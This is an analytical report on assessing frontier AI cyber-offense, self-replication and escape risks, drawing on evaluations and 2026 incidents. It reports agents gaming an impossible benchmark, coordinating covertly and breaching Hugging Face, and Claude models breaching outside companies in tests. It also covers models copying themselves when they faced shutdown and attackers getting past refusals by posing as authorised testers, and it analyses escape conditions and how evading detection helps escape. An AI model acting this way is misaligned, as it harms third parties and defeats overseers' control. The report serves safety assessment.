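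Finding a flaw is harder to score, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software. Many tests therefore use software with a known weakness. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, also has a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of these challenges (38 per cent), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent).

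In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a flaw in a practice system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A correct flag is good evidence that the attack code works, which makes these tasks easy to mark. A failure is less informative, because the model may have missed the flaw or found it but been unable to exploit it. An assessor can tell which happened by describing the flaw to the model and running the task again.

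AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice tasks require one to three years in cybersecurity, and expert tasks require ten or more. Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time.

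Those scores still don't measure most of what an intruder does. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that capture-the-flag tasks lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. Capturing an expert-level flag might take great skill, but it doesn't require the model to choose which of twenty machines to attack first, or to keep track of what it found the day before.

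### The Last Ones

AISI built its simulated networks to test that kind of sustained work. The best known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

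Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April 2026 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave 2 of 10, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* records.)

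These scores are rough because each is based on only ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three about 37 per cent of the time. There is other evidence that the later version was better. It also completed AISI's second network, an industrial one called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

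Completion rates can also exaggerate a change in skill. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt. A model would need about a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step to finish 30 per cent of the time, since 0.963 to the power of 32 is about 0.3. It would need about 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent of the time, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete takeovers. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the same effect applies, so the fact that a model averages 22 steps and rarely finishes is little reassurance about its successor.

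AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model that stalls partway through an attack may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or may be unable to sustain planning over a long attack. An assessor who wants to separate expertise from agency needs to know which. One way to find out is to give a fresh copy of the model that step alone. If the copy succeeds, the original probably lost track of its plan. If the copy also fails, but continues normally once someone gives it the result of the step, the model lacked the skill. The location of a stall can also be misleading. Mythos Preview's first failures on Cooling Tower came in the ordinary office systems, so they showed very little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

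The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The lack of defenders matters most when a model tries again after failing, because in a monitored network the first failure that set off an alarm might well end the attacker's access.

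### How fast the tests are running out

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking with a method similar to METR's, using its shorter tasks rather than the simulated networks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

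The uncertainty comes largely from the tasks. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time, so the suite could no longer measure its limit. The choice of models matters less, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

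AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget in the simulated networks. Without this cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The capped results are useful for comparing models over time, but they understate what a model could do for an attacker who paid for more tokens. Cheating is a problem here too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

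### A hardened network

By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average, The Decoder reported. AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with protected administrator accounts, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, so the models had to find one that the designers didn't know about.

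AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal, a credential for an administrator account in the research section, in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, despite its strong results on the easier network. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in that title, but its median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

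How the models worked matters more to an assessor than the cost. AISI gave them only the goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. This is good evidence of both expertise and agency, because textbook knowledge alone would not have given the models a route to follow, and they had to be able to plan to use what their experiments revealed.

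Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.

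AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. This claim is reasonable for the models' skill inside a network, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It is less convincing for a complete attack, because the models began further inside than AISI intended and never had to avoid a defender. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would complete 12 runs out of 12 about one time in twenty.

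The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although in practice attackers have used models as help.

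### Two attacks that people directed

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

People chose the targets and built the framework that ran the agents. They divided the work into innocent-looking pieces and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The agents explored networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. People approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to a break-in and deciding what to steal. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical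 decisions in each campaign.

This is roughly level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, at which the user approves consequential actions. The percentage is a poor measure of how much the people mattered, because a single decision to steal a database can matter more than hundreds of routine commands. People were also needed to catch errors, since Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

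Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic had the conversations on its own servers, and they are strong evidence of what the operators asked for and what Claude did. But it didn't publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other security teams look for the same attack, and several researchers criticised it for that. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent therefore depends on Anthropic's own account.

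On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream disclosed the second case, an operation against Taiwanese government systems in early July. The attackers used two freely available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, Dream says it found the attackers' whole workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own target or technique, in 12 waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

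According to AI Central, the agents searched vulnerability databases and security publications for attacks suited to the systems they had found, changed tactics when an attempt failed, and moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. People had combined the frameworks and added software to coordinate the agents, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, and they got past the models' refusals by presenting the attack as an authorised test. AI Central therefore goes too far in describing the agents as acting without human direction. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, relaying the Financial Times, uses the more careful phrase "minimal human oversight".

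Even that is hard to verify. Files in a workspace can show which commands the agents ran, but not necessarily what a person read or decided between runs. Someone could have reviewed the results and picked the next target in any of the eleven gaps between the twelve waves. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* records that Taiwan later confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas but did not attribute it to China. This supports Dream's account that an attack took place and involved AI, but doesn't settle how autonomous it was. Dream dates the operation to 1 to 4 July, whereas Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* reports that the ministry said it began on 20 July. Dream sells security products and has a commercial reason to stress how new the attack was, though that doesn't make its account wrong.

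Neither operation seems to have depended on rare knowledge. GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard, openly available hacking tools, and the agents in Taiwan looked up published flaws. AI helped the attackers mainly by persisting at dull work and pursuing many targets at once. Both cases are therefore closer to "agency only" than one might expect from the expert-level scores. An assessor who looked only at those scores could have underrated weaker models in a good scaffold.

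### What the thresholds count

OpenAI defines two cyber levels. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and there are two ways to do that. It can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks. A model also has two ways to reach Critical:

- With tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention".
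- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

The words "without human intervention" make the condition a test of autonomy as well as expertise. A model that found the same flaws with an expert's help would not meet it, however dangerous the pair might be. The wording also leaves open what counts as intervention. Restarting a crashed program presumably wouldn't count, but telling the model which of two leads to follow could be decisive.

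In GTG-1002, people made four to six decisions in each campaign, so the operation did involve human intervention, but making those decisions hardly hindered the attackers. OpenAI's High level could still cover a model that needs this little human input, because it is based on automation and scale and doesn't require people to be absent. At High, OpenAI requires security controls, protection against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use (critics and OpenAI disagreed over whether the last of these applied to GPT-5.3-Codex). At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model that needed one expert hint a day could stay below Critical and so not trigger this requirement.

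The simulated networks fit these levels imperfectly. The Last Ones is weakly defended, so even ten completions out of ten would not show that a model can automate operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Zero Energy is much closer to the second condition for Critical, since the models were given only a goal, the network was hardened and the methods were new. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. The behaviour does support that rating, but "from start to finish" should include breaking into the network, and the configuration error meant that the models did not have to do all of that themselves.

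Google has a single cyber level. A model reaches it by providing enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't mention autonomy, so a model can reach the level whether it advises an attacker, works under one or runs the operation alone. This avoids the problem with human hints. GTG-1002 would fall under the definition if the added harm were large enough.

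A single risk level can't show when the danger shifts from a model's advice to its actions. Assessors have to record which one creates the danger, because limiting a model's tools, accounts or number of copies helps only against its actions. Uplift also assumes an attacker who receives help. When agents attack a system that nobody asked them to attack, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm falls outside Google's misuse level, so Google has to catch it in its misalignment assessment.

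Google recommends fairly modest protection for the weights of such a model because it assumes that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage if someone stole them. Similar abilities also become available without any theft, and AISI has measured roughly how long defenders have before that happens. In mid-2026 the best models with published weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost about $1.19 for a full-length run on a simulated network, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6, though it got less far. Google's assumption is weakest for old systems that organisations can't scan, update or monitor effectively. Haigh now advises organisations to find and fix flaws within hours and to take these old systems offline.

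## Assessing self-exfiltration, replication and persistence

A system that can break into computers may also be able to copy itself onto them, and people may then be unable to switch it off. Assessors look for three abilities. Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of its developer's or operator's systems without permission. Autonomous replication is a system setting up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Persistence is a system continuing to run, or regaining the ability to run, after its operators or defenders try to stop it.

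Self-exfiltration, replication and persistence all require agency. If an employee smuggles a chat model's weights out on a drive, that is ordinary theft rather than self-exfiltration. An agent's purpose can still come from a person. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes criminals who release a self-copying agent from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. The criminals' task is easier because they can start with published weights, whereas an agent inside a company would first have to get its own weights out or recreate them.

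### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

After the incidents of summer 2026, people used "rogue AI" and "escape" for several different events. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separated four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and the other two were still hypothetical. An assessor needs slightly finer distinctions, because copying weights, running them and keeping them running call for different tests. The table roughly matches these events to the four types.

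| Event | What it means | Nearest type | Known cases by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a test environment | The system acts on computers outside those meant to contain it | Breaking out | Yes |
| Entering someone else's system | The system gains access that the owner did not allow | Breaking in | Yes |
| Copying its weights out | A copy of the network exists beyond its operator's control | Full escape | Only in tests |
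| Running copies elsewhere | A copy works without the original | Full escape | Only in tests |
| Surviving attempts at removal | The system keeps running while people try to stop it | Full escape or insider infiltration | Partly, inside OpenAI |

A model can escape containment without breaching outside systems, and it can also breach them without escaping. Hindustan Times' *Perils of independent, artificial minds* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of a model, challenged to escape from an isolated computer, had reached the wider internet but had not breached any outside company. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* points out that in many of the recent cases the testers had given the models internet access, so those models broke into outside systems without having to escape. OpenAI's agents both escaped and broke into an outside company's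 systems when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

In a break-out, the model's weights can stay on the developer's servers while the model sends commands to other machines, so the developer can end the activity by stopping the model. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, give this as their reason for testing mainly models with published weights. If an agent built on one of OpenAI's models copies only its surrounding software, both the original and the copy stop working when OpenAI turns off its server. A full escape is much more serious than a break-out because the developer can no longer stop the model this way.

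Insider infiltration is harder to assess. A system that gained hidden control of computers inside the organisation that runs it would not need to move its weights. Whether this was still hypothetical in October is debatable. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the July agents took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that after Hugging Face locked the agents out, they carried on inside OpenAI for six days, until OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting them down. This was persistence of a kind, but outlasting a lockout by one victim is much easier than outlasting an operator who knows about the agents and is trying to remove them.

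### What a full escape requires

A full escape has several necessary conditions, and an assessor can look for evidence on each one separately.

1. Access to the weights. Anyone can meet this condition if the developer has published them. Otherwise the system needs permission to read them or a way past the controls.
2. A way to move them out. The files are large. One of the models in the tests by Air and colleagues took up about 119 gigabytes, so a transfer is something that defenders could notice.
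3. Computing power. The destination needs specialised chips with enough memory to run the model.
4. Money, or something that replaces it. Someone has to pay for the chips and electricity, unless the system steals the use of them.
5. A working installation. The copied network has to run and respond, and it needs a scaffold before it can act.
6. Continued operation under pursuit. The copy has to keep running once its former operator, the owner of the machine or the police start looking for it.

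Suppose the system has the same chance, p, of meeting each of the six conditions, and that meeting some doesn't change its chance of meeting the rest. Its chance of meeting all six is then p⁶, which is 53 per cent if p is 90 per cent and 5 per cent if p is 60 per cent.

If the system can make three independent tries at each step without anyone noticing, its chance of passing each step rises from 60 to about 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³), and its chance of meeting all six conditions rises from 5 to about 67 per cent.

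That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that no one notices the failed tries. If no failed try leads someone to end the whole attempt, the chance of a full escape is 67 per cent. If half of them do, it drops to 17 per cent, and if all of them do, it is back to 5 per cent. A system that got only one try per step would need to succeed 94 per cent of the time at each step to reach 67 per cent overall. For a system of middling ability, going unnoticed can therefore raise the chance of escape as much as a very large improvement in skill, and an assessor who measures only skill will miss a major influence on the result.

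Noticing failures helps defenders much less against a system that rarely fails. If the system has a 99 per cent chance of success at each step, it has a 94 per cent chance of meeting all six conditions on the first try. Defenders would then have to notice the successful steps, such as the transfer itself.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because a developer that guards its weights carelessly is likely to monitor its network carelessly too. Suppose half of all developers are lax, giving the system a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, and half are strict, giving it 30 per cent. The average per step is still 60 per cent, but the average chance of a full escape is about 27 per cent, over five times the simple estimate, and nearly all of that comes from the lax developers. Retries are not fully independent either, which lowers the estimate. Because the inputs are guesses,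 the calculation is more useful for finding which step or safeguard matters most than for estimating the chance of escape.

### What the replication tests have measured

METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, began this line of testing in 2023. It gave simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles, and the agents could complete only the easiest. OpenAI and Google later ran similar tests that split replication into sub-tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, both companies reported that models up to OpenAI's o3-mini, tested in February 2025, could complete few of the key sub-tasks.

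AISI built a larger set of tasks, called RepliBench, that covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing a model on new computers, and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. A model passes if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if attempts are independent, it needs only about a 7 per cent chance per attempt to pass half the time. In a real escape, unlike in a test, the failed attempts might well draw attention.

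The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models' average success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. The tasks are simplified, and in RepliBench the evaluators score each one separately, so no model has to carry the result of one step into the next. By the arithmetic above, a model could average 60 per cent on separate tasks and still have a very low chance of completing the whole sequence. The rise is therefore good evidence that models are getting better at the individual steps, but only weak evidence about whether they can complete the whole sequence.

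Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the complete copying process. They connected 32 models to a scaffold that could run commands, told each system to replicate itself, and gave it no procedure to follow. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate copy with the same functions, running on the target device and able to respond. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. A system with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten trials about a third of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to replicate themselves.

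The researchers made this test easier by using models small enough to copy quickly, telling them to replicate, and choosing a target device that each system could already access. The target was also a simulated machine on their own server. The results cover the fifth condition well and the second in part, but provide little evidence about the first, third, fourth or sixth.

The same researchers also tested harder situations. In one, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself without being told to. In another, the target lacked some of the necessary software or storage. Some trials succeeded in both situations, so the ability doesn't depend entirely on ideal conditions, but successful cases alone do not establish how often this would happen.

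*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds a self-replication scenario with limited resources and a persistent threat of termination. It still defines replication as installing a complete, working copy on other machines without human supervision. The limited resources make the scenario more realistic, because an escaped system would rarely find a suitable machine available. The threat of termination makes it less realistic, because it gives the system an obvious reason to copy itself. Success would therefore be fair evidence of ability but poor evidence of what the system does when nobody threatens it.

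### Hacking a machine and copying onto it

Until May 2026, the published tests either gave the agent access to its target or studied hacking separately. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and replication together. Their agent had to find and exploit a weakness in a web application, obtain login details, take control of the machine, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer. The table shows results for the first target and excludes runs where the model refused.

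| Model | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (published weights) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (published weights) | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (published weights) | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 took control of the target every time but almost never finished the task. It usually failed to transfer the files, and when it did transfer them, it often couldn't get the copy running. The break-in was already within reach in 2025, so the gain from 6 to 81 per cent over nine months came entirely from copying and installation. This work is neither secret nor especially advanced, and system administrators routinely do similar things. The difficulty is in keeping a long job going and fixing what breaks, so the progress was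 mainly in agency.

Only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense of copying themselves. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 per cent success rate for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another developer's model. OpenAI's models also tried to copy Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33 per cent of runs, and GPT-5 never succeeded.

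Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, particularly for models with published weights, but it raises the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, and counting these as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124, and its rate falls from 19 to 7 per cent. Refusals were also inconsistent and depended on wording, so they give little protection against someone willing to rephrase the request.

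Records of individual steps improve the chain calculation. Of 47 runs with Qwen3.5-122B, 30 gained full control of the target. The agent was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, and it did so in 15 runs. The second agent found the model's files in 12 runs and copied them in 9, and all 9 copies worked. Each step's success rate covers only the runs that completed the previous step, so multiplying the rates gives exactly 9 out of 47, or 19 per cent, without assuming that the steps are independent.

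The records also show that Qwen3.5-122B's weakest step was starting the second agent. It failed there in half of the runs in which it had gained control, whereas Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27 of 28. If Qwen3.5-122B had matched that rate and done no worse at later steps, its overall success rate would have been about 37 per cent. Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to time limits on transfers and to agents running out of space in their context windows. Better scaffolding could prevent some of these failures without changing the model, so the measured rates probably underestimate what the same weights could do.

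A copy becomes more dangerous if it can make further copies. When the researchers restarted the agent from a copied Qwen3.5-122B, it succeeded against a second target in 9 per cent of runs and against a third in 6 per cent. With a single try each time, a chain would reach the third target about once in a thousand attempts, but a copy that stays unnoticed can keep trying. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, starting from a single prompt and without further human help. This one completed chain shows that replication is possible outside a single laboratory's server, but not how often it would succeed.

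The researchers made the targets easy. Each had one planted, easy weakness, stored login details where the application could reveal them, and lacked the usual layers of defence. Every target also had suitable chips and enough storage. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and replicate. The researchers did not test whether an agent could find vulnerable machines with the right chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

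### Whether rogue copies could last

These experiments ended when the researchers switched the machines off. The harm a model could do if it really escaped depends on whether its copies could find hardware, pay for it and avoid removal, and assessors disagree about this. OpenAI has moved replication to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" supports the more worried view, since it found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying on a large scale. Air and colleagues argue that speed adds to the concern, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Once copies are running on many people's machines, no single operator can stop them all.

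Speed of copying is less important than it looks, because a population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If a copy makes b new ones a day and lasts L days, the average number of successors is

R = b × L

If a copy lasts for the 10-day median and takes over a suitable machine every 5 days, R is 2, and ten copies become about 10,000 after ten generations. If it needs 20 days to find and take over each machine, R is 0.5, and ten copies fall to fewer than one after four generations. Cutting the installation time from an hour to a minute would make almost no difference. The outcome depends on how quickly copies find machines and how quickly they are removed, and replication tests so far have measured neither under realistic conditions.

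The opposing view is that an escaped model would be unable to get enough hardware and would be tracked down. Few computers on the internet have suitable chips, and the most capable models may need large amounts of specialised equipment. Renting is possible but expensive. Air and colleagues put the price of the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. An income of $1 million a year would therefore support between 57 and 114 copies of a fairly small model. To earn that money, the copies would have to compete with companies that run similar or better models and don't have to hide.

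ITWeb finds the cost less reassuring. Following a paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, it lists four things that a self-sustaining agent must do together: earn revenue, hold its own funds, buy computing power and replicate. The July agents did none of them. ITWeb argues that people could already buy a solution for each requirement, so the remaining work is procurement rather than research. This is a fair warning about a company or criminal that sets up such an agent on purpose, but it is less convincing for an escaped agent, which would have to meet all four requirements at once, at a profit, while people searched for it.

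A system can also get computing power by stealing it. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* described a criminal tool that finds AI models left open on the internet and uses them to plan its attacks at the owners' expense. The security company Symantec obtained the tool's instructions because the operators sent them to a decoy posing as an unprotected model. The operators instructed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The decoy ran none of the commands, so the case is evidence of what the criminals intended but not of whether the attacks worked.

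The tool weakens the claim that an escaped AI system would find no hardware, since there are apparently enough exposed models to attract criminals. It also suggests that a system might not need its own weights to persist. An agent's instructions and records could move from one exposed model to another, and a defender who searched only for stolen weights would miss it. But an escaped system would have to compete for those machines. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period. Owners would also have a reason to investigate if their bills suddenly rose.

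Much of the dispute depends on how capable the escaped model is. *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity*, a forum post, describes an exercise in which experts and former officials played out a scenario with a superintelligent AI. The players shut down the AI internationally, but they took several months to secure everything, and by then a copy was hidden on a few computers. They largely agreed that the AI would probably win. A role-playing exercise reflects what its players already believe, so it is weak evidence about the outcome. But it does show that the hardware argument assumes an escaped model needs many copies to be dangerous, whereas a model far more capable than the people hunting it might need only a few.

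Current models don't fit that description. The ones that can run on a single chip completed the process in at most a third of attempts against undefended targets, and defenders have access to stronger models. It now seems plausible that a few copies could survive for some weeks on neglected machines, particularly if criminals release and maintain them. To grow into a large, self-supporting population, the copies would have to succeed at finding hardware and earning money, which nobody has demonstrated. But smaller models are improving quickly, and each improvement increases the number of machines that could host a capable copy.

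The hardware argument also fails completely for a system that stays in its developer's data centre. The weights, chips, electricity and a working installation are already there, so five of the six conditions are met and only continued operation remains. An assessor therefore has to find out whether the developer can identify and stop every running copy of its model, including copies that the model's own agents started.

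## Assessing what an agent tends to do when it has the opportunity

An agent that can start hidden copies of itself may never do it. An assessor therefore also has to estimate the agent's propensity, or how likely it is to try. Propensity matters because an agent can cause harm that its user never requested. It hardly matters for a tool that only answers questions, where the assessor can concentrate on what a malicious user would want.

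### Capability, opportunity and propensity together

For an agent to cause such harm, it must have an opportunity, take it and succeed. The probability is a product of three terms, where the bar means "given":

P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

The expected number of harmful events depends on how often an agent has the opportunity to cause harm, how often it tries when it has the opportunity (its propensity), and how often it succeeds when it tries (its capability). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs an agent on a million tasks. One task in 100 gives the agent access to something it could damage, the agent oversteps in one in 1,000 of those tasks, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The company should expect one harmful event. With the same access in every task, the company should expect 100, although the model hasn't changed.

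If capability, opportunity or propensity is very low, the product of the three is low too, so an assessor can base a whole assessment on that one term. For example, METR based its judgement of GPT-5 on capability because the model's time horizon was so short. An assessor can also rely on opportunity if the system is isolated, or on propensity if training has made the model stay within its instructions.

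Each of these arguments is valid only while the estimate is accurate, and the three terms can change together. A more capable agent may get through the barriers meant to deny it an opportunity. In that case, an assessor who raises only the capability term after an upgrade will underestimate the risk.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI was relying on isolation in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The instructions said that any other method would fail. But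 an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which made the task impossible for many agents.

Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

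METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce a correct answer for any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. The first accounts said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Scorer information was the primary motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. METR had little time to check these tags.

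The attack on Hugging Face, a real company, depended on the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. An assessor who had considered only what agents stood to gain from attacking Hugging Face would probably have missed this pathway.

METR also found agents that described the attack as outside their task, and none that concluded it was allowed. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

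Anthropic's incidents also began with a mistaken belief that the test environment was isolated. A misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in six of these runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all working on capture-the-flag tasks.

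In one case, an Anthropic model reportedly stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system. Google says Gemini did the same in its own incident. Stopping is better than continuing, but a model that stops only after breaking in has already caused part of the harm.

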